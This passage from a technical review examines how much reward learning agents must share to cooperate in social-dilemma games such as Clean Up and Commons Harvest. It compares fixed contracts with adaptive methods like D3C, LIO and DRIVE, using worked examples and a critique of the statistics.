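| 5:3 | 0.22 | 524 (30) | 0.27 | 4,289 (674) | 0.20 |
| 4:3 | 0.18 | | | 4,313 (504) | 0.17 |

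Willis and colleagues conclude that s* lies between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. Agents in Commons Harvest became fully cooperative once they valued their own reward no more than two and a half times as highly as any one co-player's. In Clean Up, the ratio had to fall to two. The required relative weight w is therefore at most 0.4 in the first game and 0.5 in the second. With seven agents, these weights mean giving away 71% and 75% of one's reward.

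In Commons Harvest at s = 0.45, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so the five groups must have ended very differently. Four groups stuck near 100 and one that had recovered would produce about these numbers. By s = 0.29, all five groups had recovered. The estimate of s* is thus the share at which the last group recovered, and some groups probably recovered at higher shares.

### The full-time cleaner

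Clean Up has no such collapse. In one recorded run before the contract, three agents cleaned the river at the start of the episode, left to pick apples as soon as any appeared, and came back only when pollution had stopped the apples from growing. After training with reward exchange, one of the three had become a full-time cleaner. It picked no apples, and its reward came from its share of what the others picked.

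Reward exchange makes cleaning less of a sacrifice. Suppose a group earns a total reward of 4,613 with s = 0.25, and one agent only cleans. Without transfers, the cleaner would get nothing and the others would average 769. With transfers, the cleaner gets 577 and the others average 673.

Cleaners do much worse if agents learn to care about others' rewards without exchanging any. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes four agents trained on a collective reward in Clean Up, two of which always started near the orchard and two near the waste. One agent learned to monopolise the apples while another mostly cleaned. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents with several kinds of concern for others in Clean Up, a harvesting game and a game in which some agents must pull a lever so that others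 can leave. The most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing, which a real owner would be unlikely to accept for its agent.

### Schelling diagrams

To check that these games are social dilemmas, Willis and colleagues use a kind of graph that the economist Thomas Schelling introduced in 1973. A Schelling diagram has two curves, which show what one more player earns by cooperating and by defecting, depending on how many of the others cooperate. For the five-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator gives up 1 and provides 3 to the others in total, the curves have these values:

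| Co-players who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for cooperating | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Reward for defecting | 1 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 4 |

Defecting always pays 1 more, but both curves rise, and four cooperating co-players make a cooperator better off than a defector among defectors.

In a Markov game, researchers first have to choose which policies count as cooperation and defection. For Commons Harvest and Clean Up, Willis and colleagues took defectors from a group trained without sharing and cooperators from a group trained at s*. They then ran 225 episodes with every possible mix of the two. In Commons Harvest, the total reward rose with each additional cooperator, although every agent would have earned more by defecting. Defectors typically picked the last apple in a patch, while cooperators were more restrained. Clean Up also met the conditions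 for a social dilemma. Both kinds of agent cleaned the river, but cooperators tended to start cleaning at a lower level of pollution. The total reward jumped when a second cooperator joined the first, because pollution falls only when at least two agents clean at once.

Other researchers have defined cooperation and defection differently. According to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), Hughes and colleagues made defectors for Clean Up in 2018 by training some agents that were unable to clean, and made cooperators by giving the rest a small group reward. Their defectors therefore contributed nothing, whereas those of Willis and colleagues cleaned late. Like Willis and colleagues, they found a social dilemma, in which an agent does better by defecting when its four co-players all cooperate.

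A Schelling diagram contains the quantities needed to calculate s*. The gap between the curves is the cooperator's sacrifice k, and the change in the co-players' rewards gives B. In the table above, k is 1 and B is 4 × 0.75 = 3, which again gives s* = 3/7. Willis and colleagues do not calculate s* this way for their games. The calculation would show only when an agent prefers one of the two chosen policies to the other, but a learner can also find a third.

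The threshold can depend heavily on which policies are measured. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) measured rewards in a two-agent harvesting game where agents could stun each other. Two agents that never stunned and sometimes waited for apples to regrow earned about 0.3 each per step. Two that stunned each other and stripped the trees earned 0.06 each. When only one agent did this, it earned 0.9 and its victim lost 0.01. The paper treats the game as a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the four rewards are in the right order. But the total is 0.89 with one defector and only 0.6 with none, so the game fails the first condition for a social dilemma. The formula gives a threshold of 0.31/(0.31 + 0.6), or 0.34, which is below equal division. If one stunning agent can collect 0.9, two peaceful agents could presumably earn more than 0.6 in total with a better policy, which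 would change the threshold.

### A game that only looked like a dilemma

Reward exchange did not help in Externality Mushrooms. The total reward even fell slightly as the agents shared more.

The Schelling diagram suggests a reason. Its cooperators were agents taken from the end of pretraining, and its defectors were new agents trained in a group of five from the start. The group's total reward was highest when one of the five agents defected, so cooperating did not always raise it. In most cases, an agent also earned more for itself by cooperating, so there was little incentive to defect that a contract could remove.

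Willis and colleagues find that eating green mushrooms is the better choice even for an agent that cares only about itself. A red mushroom gives the eater a reward of 1 and a green one gives it only 0.4, but eating a green mushroom makes more green ones grow, and the agent gets a fifth of the reward from each one that anybody eats later.

The new agents never discovered this, because the benefit comes many steps after eating. They ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and ended up with less than 40 each. Agents that had started alone did discover it, because a lone agent gets the full 2 from a green mushroom and so has an immediate reason to prefer green. In a pair, both colours give the same immediate reward. By the time green gave less immediate reward than red, the agents had already learned to eat it.

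A poor result can therefore come from a failure to learn rather than a conflict of interest, and the two need different remedies. In a preprint of the paper, Willis and colleagues note that the game meets the looser definition of a social dilemma used by Melting Pot. Their own conclusion covers only the two policies they compared. A blue mushroom adds 3 to the total and a green one only 2, so a group that ate blue mushrooms might do even better, though eating them is a sacrifice for the individual. None of the trained groups seems to have tried this on a large scale, even with a team reward.

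### Escaping a selfish habit and avoiding one

To check their estimates, Willis and colleagues trained new groups in Commons Harvest and Clean Up. This time, they took agents that had only played alone and put all seven together at once. Each group trained with full self-interest, with a team reward, at s*, or with a share slightly above the estimated range.

Without sharing, the agents again failed to cooperate. They cooperated with a team reward and at s*, and did best at s*. Willis and colleagues suggest that agents which keep more of their own reward get a clearer signal of what they did well. The evidence that s* works better than a team reward is modest, since it comes from five seeds. In the main experiment, there was no statistically significant difference when agents shared more than s* requires.

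Xu and colleagues found something similar in their own version of seven-agent Clean Up, in which agents care about the logarithms of one another's rewards. With a learning method based on PPO, a group with a relative weight of 0.7 collected the most apples. A weight of 0.2 was too low, and full weight did worst. With another method, 0.5 was best, though those runs were very noisy. When they used ordinary sums of rewards at full weight, only two of the seven agents learned to harvest. Their episodes lasted only 100 steps and their weights apply to logarithms, so the numbers are not directly comparable with a threshold of 0.4 to 0.5. But the results also suggest that independent learners do best with somewhat less than full sharing.

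Groups that kept slightly more than s* also reached cooperation, but more slowly. Groups that kept that much in the main experiment had remained below the best total because they started from a different point. In the Stag Hunt, a contract can be too weak to make a population of foragers cooperate but strong enough if the population includes a few hunters. Similarly, a weak contract can keep agents from becoming selfish even if it can't make selfish agents cooperate.

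The pretraining results point the same way. Suppose that picking one apple too many earns an agent a reward of 1 but reduces the group's later rewards by L, spread evenly over all n agents. Selfish agents then hold back if L/n is at least 1. Four agents held back and five did not, so L would be between 4 and 5, and the most that seven agents could keep while still holding back would be between 57% and 71% of their rewards. In the experiments, they had to go down to about 30% before they held back. Habit may explain part of the gap, because the groups of two to four started with restraint learned in a smaller group, while the group of seven started with a habit of overpicking. L could also be smaller in a group that has collapsed, since another agent soon picks any apple left on the tree.

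Willis and colleagues recommend using s* anyway, because a group with a weaker contract may still fall into a selfish equilibrium. This makes sense if the designer doesn't know how the agents already behave. A designer who controls the training from the start could try a smaller transfer first.

Agents that have only played alone have already learned restraint, though, because an agent alone in an orchard bears all the losses from overharvesting. The experiment shows that slightly weaker contracts can preserve this restraint, but agents with no experience at all might need stronger ones.

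### How firm the numbers are

The ratios are far apart, so even a perfect experiment could place the threshold only within a range. The choice of significance cut-off adds more uncertainty. If Willis and colleagues had used the more common cut-off of 0.05, the p-value of 0.06 at s = 0.29 would not have counted as significant, and Clean Up's threshold would have risen to between 0.29 and 0.33, the same as in Commons Harvest.

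The published p-values also don't look like the output of a standard Dunnett's test. That test pools the variation from all groups, so with five runs in each, a higher average always gets a higher p-value. But in Clean Up, the average of 4,313 has a p-value of 0.17, while the lower average of 4,289 has one of 0.20. The published values match separate t-tests of each level against the best, uncorrected for multiple comparisons. A Dunnett's test on the five Clean Up levels in the table gives roughly 0.2 for s = 0.29 and 0.01 for s = 0.33, which again moves the range up. The estimate for Commons Harvest doesn't change. So there is little evidence that Clean Up requires more sharing than Commons Harvest.

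Failing to find a significant difference between two levels doesn't show that they are equally good. With runs as variable as those in Clean Up, a level at which players truly earned about 400 (9%) less than at the best level would pass the test roughly half the time. Noisier experiments yield fewer significant differences, so they tend to give higher estimates of how much reward players can keep. It would be safer to decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, say 5%, and require evidence that the loss is smaller than that.

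The agents had also trained for longer by the time they reached s = 0.29, because they had first completed a full stage at 0.33. Learning is slowest near the threshold, so the groups at 0.33 may have needed more training. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that longer training or more seeds could change the results slightly. Keeping some groups at 0.33 for another 9,000 episodes would help separate the effect of the contract from the effect of extra training.

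Recovery from a selfish start does not prove that cooperation is dominant. In the Stag Hunt with s = 0.7, foraging is still an equilibrium, but a population leaves it once only slightly more than 5% of its members hunt. Learners that explore at random could easily reach that share by chance.

The agents in Commons Harvest never came close to the best possible outcome. Seven agents sharing their rewards earned about 500 in total, less than one agent earned alone. With a team reward, all seven would have earned more if one had harvested as it did when alone and the other six had stood in an empty corner. The measured s* is therefore the share at which these learners do their best, and better learners might have a different threshold.

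More capable agents can still fail to cooperate. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent language models in extended versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest with hidden rules that the models had to discover. In teams of five copies of the same model, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning, and every team eventually exhausted the apples in the harvesting game, even the team of Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in both games. In a mixed team, one cooperative agent kept the river clean, though this lowered its own reward, but no single agent could keep the apples from running out in the harvesting game. The models could neither talk nor exchange rewards, so the experiment does not show how much reward sharing they would have needed.

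### A level set by the worst state

Roesch and colleagues take a more theoretical route for games with two players. They assume that a sequential dilemma has certain critical states, in which the choice between a cooperative and a selfish policy forms a small social dilemma of its own. Let R be what each player can expect from that state onwards if both cooperate, and T what a player can expect by defecting against a cooperator. If a lone cooperator gets nothing and T is greater than R, the selfishness level of the state is

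α = (T − R)/(2R − T)

The selfishness level of the whole game is the highest level in any critical state. Suppose a forest has one state with R = 3 and T = 4, and another with R = 3 and T = 5. The selfishness levels of these states are 1/2 and 2, so the players could keep three quarters of their rewards in the first state but only three fifths in the second. A contract for the whole game has to limit them to three fifths, even if they rarely reach the second state.

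This method is more conservative than that of Willis and colleagues, in which a state that agents rarely visit has little effect on the total. It is also much harder to apply, because it requires finding all the critical states and knowing what each policy would earn from there. The definition covers only two players, and the formula fails when T exceeds 2R, as in the harvesting game with stunning.

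Roesch and colleagues could not calculate the selfishness level in their simulations of Clean Up and a harvesting game, so they set α by hand. They report noticeably higher welfare with α = 100, averaged over five runs. That corresponds to a relative weight of 100/101, or 0.99. With seven agents, each would keep 14.4% of its own reward, compared with 14.3% under equal division. All the agents also used the same network, so none could learn a separate policy to exploit the others. The full version of the paper, *Selfishness Level Induces Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, calls this analysis exploratory. The analysis supports the claim that a reward very close to a team reward helps in these games, but it does not show how much less sharing would have been enough.

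## Agents that learn how much to give

In the threshold experiments so far, the researchers controlled how much the agents shared. Willis and colleagues lowered the retained share in nine fixed steps. OpenAI also set the amount when it trained OpenAI Five, a team of five agents for the video game Dota 2. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI raised a "team spirit" setting by hand during training, which lowered each agent's retained share from 76% to 20%, an equal split among the five.

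Agents can instead adjust how much reward they share while they play. Nobody then has to work out the threshold in advance, but the agents must learn how much to give as well as how to act. Some of these systems move reward between agents, while others change only the agents' objectives.

### How D3C adjusts the shares

D3C stands for decentralised, differentiable, dynamic compromise. Gemp and colleagues describe outcomes as losses, which agents try to minimise, so the transfer matrix divides up losses instead of rewards. Each agent controls its own row of the matrix and starts out almost selfish, keeping 99% of its own losses.

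The aim is to lower the price of anarchy, which here is the total loss in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. Calculating it would require solving the game. The agents instead consider only the short stretch between their current strategies and the ones they will have after the next learning step. Gemp and colleagues prove that, for small steps, the price of anarchy on this stretch is approximately at most the largest of these numbers, one for each agent:

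1 + Δt × max(0, rate of change of log fᵢ′ + |gᵢ|²/(μfᵢ′))

Here fᵢ′ is agent i's loss after the transfers, gᵢ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the agent's own strategy, Δt is the step size, and μ is a constant that the user chooses. The proof assumes that losses are positive and that their gradients do not change too abruptly.

A learning agent moves in the direction that lowers its own loss, so if its loss rises anyway, the other agents' learning must be responsible. The agent then changes its row to slow the rise. This can work because any fraction of its loss that it passes to another agent becomes part of that agent's loss, which gives the other agent a reason to keep the first agent's loss low.

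In their experiments, Gemp and colleagues simplify the bound so that it also works with negative losses. Each agent tries to reduce

max(0, rate of change of fᵢ′ + ε) − ν log tᵢᵢ

where tᵢᵢ is the fraction it keeps, and ε and ν are constants. The second term is a penalty on sharing. It is zero for an agent that keeps everything and 0.69ν for one that keeps half, and it grows without limit as tᵢᵢ approaches zero.

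Reinforcement learners usually cannot calculate how fast their losses are changing, so they try a small random change to their row for a few training steps. If their return falls, they move the row in the opposite direction.

The penalty could keep transfers small, but Gemp and colleagues set ν to zero or almost zero in their experiments. The results therefore show whether agents can learn to share enough, but not whether they find the minimum needed.

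### Results in the Prisoner's Dilemma and on the road

Gemp and colleagues use a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which players can cooperate to any degree. With two players, player 1 chooses a number x₁ and has a loss of

x₁² + (x₂ − 1)²

Player 2's loss is the same with the roles swapped. Each player wants to choose 0 and have the other choose 1. Selfish players both choose 0, for a total loss of 2. The total is lowest, at 1, when both choose 1/2.

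Under a fixed contract in which each keeps a share s, both players choose 1 − s:

| Retained share | Each player's choice | Total loss | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.64 | 36% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 100% |

Only equal division reaches the optimum, and D3C found it. In the training run that Gemp and colleagues show in detail, both agents began by minimising their own losses and ended by minimising the average of the two. Across 1,000 runs, the price of anarchy fell to 1. But this game cannot show whether D3C would share too much, because equal division is both the least sharing that reaches the optimum and the most that could be useful.

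D3C also reached the optimum with ten players, but there was less to gain. Ten selfish players have a total loss of 90, only 11% above the minimum of 81. In another version, players want the others to choose 1/9 instead of 1. This divides both totals by 81, so the ratio between them is still 10/9, although Gemp and colleagues describe this version as harder and give its price of anarchy as 10.

The traffic experiment has four drivers and two routes. At first, two drivers take each route and everyone arrives in 65 minutes. A new road between the routes then gives each driver a faster way through, whatever the others do, so all four take it and the trip lasts 80 minutes. This is Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes everyone's journey longer. Selfish learners ended up at 80 minutes, while the D3C agents' average came close to the best possible time. The D3C agents also had shorter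 trips on average than the selfish learners in 1,000 randomly generated networks with the same problem.

Gemp and colleagues report travel times for this experiment but not final shares. An example shows how much sharing such a network can require. Suppose each route has a narrow road that takes 10 minutes for every driver on it and a wide road that always takes 45, and the shortcut takes no time. These numbers give the same travel times, 65 minutes without the shortcut and 80 when everyone takes it. If the drivers are split evenly between the routes and one switches to the shortcut, that driver saves 15 minutes and delays two others by 10 minutes each. The formula for equal transfers gives 20/(20 + 3 × 15), so each driver could bear at most 31% of their own travel time, compared with 25% under equal division.

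### Shares that kept moving

D3C also improved results in games where agents learn by trial and error. In Coins, two agents collect coins of two colours on a small grid. An agent gains 1 for every coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. An agent that leaves such a coin gives up 1 and makes the other agent better off by 2, or by 3 if the other agent then collects it. By the usual formula, each agent would keep between 67% and 75% of its reward under a fixed contract.

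The D3C agents earned almost as much in total as agents trained on a team reward, but their shares did not settle. In one run, they learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins for a while, and then cooperated again. They put more weight on their own rewards during the relapse. The two agents' weights tended to move together more than chance would explain.

In Clean Up with five agents, D3C raised both total and individual rewards above those of selfish learners. Agents trained on a team reward always split into three that ate apples and two that only cleaned. The D3C agents took turns eating and cleaning, and all of them earned something. In a harvesting game, D3C improved on selfish learning only slowly.

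Agents can also learn whom to share with. Gemp and colleagues simulated an election with two parties of two candidates each. Candidates who attack a rival in their own party hurt that party's chances in the final vote. After 1,000 steps, the candidates in each party had become a team, though the two parties still competed. Each candidate kept about 46% of its own loss, passed about 46% to its colleague and gave about 4% to each opponent.

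### Why D3C can stop short

An agent that changes its shares only when its loss rises stops changing them once all the agents' behavior has settled, even in a bad equilibrium. A positive ε keeps the agents adjusting. In Coins, Clean Up and the harvesting game, Gemp and colleagues set ε so high that agents would have updated their shares after almost every trial.

But more sharing doesn't help if the agents are stuck for another reason. Gemp and colleagues give an example with two players who already divide everything equally. Their total loss is −1 in the best outcome, −0.75 in another and 0 otherwise. From random starting points, the players end up at −0.75 in three sevenths of cases. Neither can improve the total from there by changing its own strategy slightly. As in the Stag Hunt, the result depends on which basin of attraction they start in.

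Stopping short can also protect an agent. In another example, player 1 can lower the total loss indefinitely, but only by making its own loss ever larger. D3C stopped with losses of 1.08 for player 1 and −1.16 for player 2. The total of −0.08 was only slightly better than the zero selfish players would get, but player 1 avoided an unlimited loss.

When a D3C agent passes part of its loss to another agent, the recipient ends up worse off and cannot refuse. Gemp and colleagues compare this to stealing. They tried letting agents volunteer to take on others' losses instead, but this made little progress in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

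D3C agents can provably do better than selfish agents in the same group, but the proof depends on an unusual many-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which players lose when two others cooperate with each other. With three players, everybody loses 2 if all defect. If two of them join D3C, they lose 1.5 each and the defector loses 2.5. In an ordinary public goods game, the defector would benefit from the others' cooperation, so this result does not show that selfish agents would generally want to join.

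### Gifts, learned incentives and traded shares

Some earlier methods gave agents an extra action to reward others. Lupu and Precup introduced this in 2020 as "gifting". In the version that Gemp and colleagues compare with their own, an agent can send another a reward of 1 and loses 1 itself. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) also describes a version in which agents have a separate budget for gifts in each episode. The giver loses none of its own reward, so these gifts add to the group's total reward until the budgets run out.

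A gift changes what the recipient prefers to do only if it depends on how the recipient acts. An unconditional gift of 1 adds the same amount to the rewards for cooperating and defecting. An agent therefore has to learn when to give. If it instead gives the recipient a share of its later earnings, the recipient has a reason to help without the agent making any further decisions.

*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) proposes gifts as a way to reduce risk while agents learn. In a Stag Hunt, for example, an agent could compensate a partner that had hunted the stag alone, so that it is safer for the partner to try again. The agents decide for themselves when to give. Their gifts can also create new equilibria in which an agent behaves well only as long as it receives gifts.

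Yang and colleagues introduced Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO) in 2020. Each agent has an additional neural network that takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs how much reward to give each of them. The agent trains this network to increase its own reward from the game minus a penalty for giving. This requires access to the other agents' policies and returns. The penalty only roughly offsets the gifts, so LIO does not keep the total reward fixed.

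LIO agents divided the work almost optimally in a simplified version of Clean Up. But Gemp and colleagues found that ordinary learners without gifts also reached the highest total reward there, so this game provides little evidence that the gifts were necessary. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), agents instead give away part of their own rewards, and decide how much by estimating how the others' behaviour affects them.

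Other researchers returned to sharing rewards. In 2022, Yi and colleagues had agents learn how much of their reward to pass to each neighbour in a network, to improve the result for the whole network. In 2023, Schmid and colleagues created a market in which agents could trade shares in one another's rewards. Unlike in D3C, both agents have to agree to a trade.

### When the scale of rewards changes

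Fixed gifts can become too small if rewards grow. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* illustrates this with MATE, a method in which agents exchange tokens worth a fixed amount. In the paper's example Prisoner's Dilemma, a token has to be worth at least 1 for cooperation to be stable. If all the rewards increase tenfold, it has to be worth at least 10.

The paper proposes a method called DRIVE, which calculates the payment from differences in reward:

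1. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts this number from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it. If there are several differences, an agent uses the lowest.

Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma keeps defecting against a cooperator. The defector reports 4, and the cooperator, whose average is 0, returns −4. The defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 4. If both players cooperate or both defect, the differences are zero and no reward moves. One player's rewards become:

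| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 4 |
| **Defect** | 0 | 1 |

Cooperation is now dominant, and the same swap makes it dominant in the Chicken and Stag Hunt games used here. Once both players cooperate, they transfer nothing, whereas two players under a contract with s = 3/4 continue to exchange a quarter of their rewards. DRIVE achieves this by making a lone defector hand over everything it earned, rather than the quarter that a fixed share would require.

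With more than two agents, DRIVE can change the total reward as well as redistribute it. If one defector earns 4 and three exploited neighbours average 0, the defector loses 4 but each neighbour gains 4, so the adjusted total is 8 higher than the actual total. Such a group could train on the adjusted rewards, but could not pay them out without money from elsewhere.

The paper tested DRIVE in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins with two or four agents, and a harvesting game with twelve. Each method ran 20 times in each setting. With constant rewards, MATE cooperated about as well as DRIVE. The experimenters then multiplied rewards by a steadily growing number, let them decay towards zero, raised them in steps or made them fluctuate. DRIVE stayed cooperative under the first three schedules and recovered from brief dips under the fourth. MATE got worse in every case except the harvesting game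 with steadily growing rewards, and LIO was robust only in Coins with four agents.

These results are an argument against fixed amounts, but not against fixed shares, which grow and shrink with the rewards.

DRIVE also depends on honest reports. If a lone defector reports nothing, it keeps its reward of 4. A neighbour can gain by understating its average, since in a pair each unit it leaves out raises its own adjusted reward by one and lowers the other agent's by one. The paper recognises false responses as a weakness. Reward exchange has a similar problem if agents can hide what they earn, but anyone who can verify earnings can enforce the exchange. Enforcing DRIVE also requires checking who should have sent a report.

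### Agents with unequal rewards

Basing payments on differences in earnings relies on the assumption that agents who behave equally well should earn about the same. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın et al., 2026) examines cases where this assumption fails. Its agents have preferences that penalise inequality, but they don't transfer any reward.

In one experiment, ten agents harvested apples. Five received a reward of 1.5 per apple and five received 0.5. An existing method that penalises agents for falling behind made the low earners stop moving. With another method, the preferences meant to support cooperation led the low earners to knock out the high earners with a beam, because this narrowed the gap.

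Demir and colleagues compare each agent's recent reward with the highest and lowest values it has reached so far. An agent then counts as ahead only if it is doing well relative to its own past rewards. Agents that can affect the environment more can also be given a stronger social preference. With these changes, both groups harvested more peacefully, and agents that could see only part of the map could rely on reports passed on by others.

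The paper's version of Coins shows how this approach differs from maximising total reward. One agent earns 1.5 for any coin and the other earns 0.5. If the high earner takes the low earner's coin, it gains 1.5 and the other loses 1, so the total reward rises by 0.5. The total rises by the same amount if the high earner leaves the coin for its owner to collect. By the usual formula, the high earner could keep at most half of its rewards, compared with three quarters if both agents earned 1. Even at an equal split, it would be indifferent between taking the coin and leaving it. With the new preferences, both agents learned to collect only their own coins.

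If the rewards measure money, the high earner has no financial reason to leave that coin, but if their scale is arbitrary, it makes more sense to compare each agent's reward with that agent's own range.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* also changes only its agents' preferences, although it calls its method reward sharing. Each agent weights its own expected future rewards by 0.3 and its partner's by 0.7, and prefers more equal outcomes. In a two-agent version of Clean Up where the cleaning tool failed half the time, the pair earned 0.31 per step, compared with 0.18 with a team reward and 0.12 when both were selfish. Both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs.

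The experimenters also made the agents more concerned for others by lowering the weight on each agent's own reward from 0.9 to 0.1. The agents cleaned more as this weight fell, but at very low weights the work and rewards were divided much less equally. A stronger preference for fairness spread the work more evenly without noticeably changing the total amount of cleaning.

### Cooperation without seeing others' rewards

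Sharing rewards requires someone to know what everyone earned. Two papers from October 2026 avoid this requirement by having agents estimate how well the others are doing.

Mohamed and colleagues train each agent to predict its own reward from what it sees and does. The agent then applies this model to the others' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place. In their Escape Room game with five agents, at least three have to pull a lever, losing 1 each, for anyone at the door to earn 10. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. With suitable preferences, agents using these estimates reached the best possible total of 17.

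The same agents always pulled the lever, and they received nothing for it. Under a contract that divided the reward equally, each of the five agents would have received 3.4.

In Clean Up, agents that knew the true rewards and wanted others to do well collected the most apples, 1,530 in total. But the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Agents that disliked inequality and estimated the rewards themselves collected about 12% less, and each earned about 270. Estimates worked less well in Commons Harvest, where agents that knew the true rewards had the highest total.

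The method assumes that agents value the same experience in roughly the same way. When two of the five agents in Clean Up valued apples twice as highly as the others did, the others could not detect this. The group still cooperated, but those two agents ended up with about twice the reward of the others.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to two players. An agent predicts how its partner will respond to an action and uses its own Q-function to estimate how good the result is from the partner's position. It adds α times this estimate to its own value for the action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, α plays the same role as the relative weight w, so it must exceed 1/3 for the agent to prefer cooperation when the partner's choice is fixed.

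Two such agents learned to cooperate with each other, but a selfish learner exploited the agent when the two were paired. With the payoffs from the example Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent averaged 0.7 and the selfish learner 3.7. Morri and colleagues then had the agent temporarily switch to a hostile policy whenever its partner's actions were worse for it than expected. The selfish learner learned to cooperate, and their combined payoff rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6.

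Retaliation worked here because the players met repeatedly and each could tell who had defected. It was less useful in a small version of Clean Up, where the main problem was dividing the work. The average total was 14 for two selfish learners, 18 when one partner always cooperated, and 16 when that partner could retaliate. The results varied too much across five runs to rank the last two with confidence.

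### Language models that negotiate a division

Language models can discuss how to divide a reward before they act. In *Shapley-Coop* (2025), each model tries to maximise its own reward, and the models negotiate transfers based on their Shapley values, or average contributions. In one example, two agents contribute equally but only one receives the reward from the environment. Their Shapley values are equal, so the one that receives the reward should pass half to the other.

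This rule divides the gains from cooperation but doesn't calculate the smallest transfer that would sustain it. Suppose two agents can earn a reward of 10 together and nothing apart, but the first agent receives all of it and helping lowers the second agent's reward by 1. To split the surplus of 9 equally, the first agent would have to transfer 5.5, although any transfer above 1 would make helping worthwhile. The equal split may be easier to agree on, but it requires more than five times the necessary transfer.

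The contracts that Tewolde and colleagues study also let players negotiate amounts, but tie payments to particular actions. No one seems to have gradually changed the share of reward that language models exchange and measured when they begin to cooperate yet. Such an experiment could test whether the models respond to the calculated threshold or cooperate for other reasons, such as a preference for equal divisions.

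### What agents lose when the share can change

Adaptive transfers can suit groups whose members, payoffs or relationships change. Agents can direct transfers to those they affect without first solving for the best fixed matrix. A method such as DRIVE can also stop transferring reward once everyone cooperates.

These methods also require agents to learn much more. Reward exchange among seven agents needs only one number, but if each agent can choose a separate share for each of the other six, the group has to learn 42. Every change in a share also alters the game in which the agents are learning to act. None of the methods above shows how much of their own reward agents could keep while still cooperating, unless someone reduces the transfers until cooperation fails.

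The harder problem is that selfish agents may prefer to stop giving. Suppose two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma each keep 70% of their rewards and have learned to cooperate, so both receive 3. If one stops sharing, it immediately receives 3.9, because its partner still cooperates and passes on 30%. But neither agent then has a reason to cooperate. Once both have learned to defect, the one that stopped sharing receives 1.3 and its partner 0.7.

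An agent that judges the change before its partner has adapted sees only the gain of 0.9 and misses the loss of 1.7 that follows. In Coins and Clean Up, Gemp and colleagues' agents tested each change for only 5 to 10 training steps, which may be too few to reveal such a loss. Longer trials would show more of the consequences, but would slow learning and make it harder to tell which agent's change caused them.

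A binding fixed share removes this temptation because nobody can withdraw it after the others begin to cooperate. A group could still use adaptive learning to find a promising pattern of transfers, then fix it by contract and test whether smaller shares would also work.
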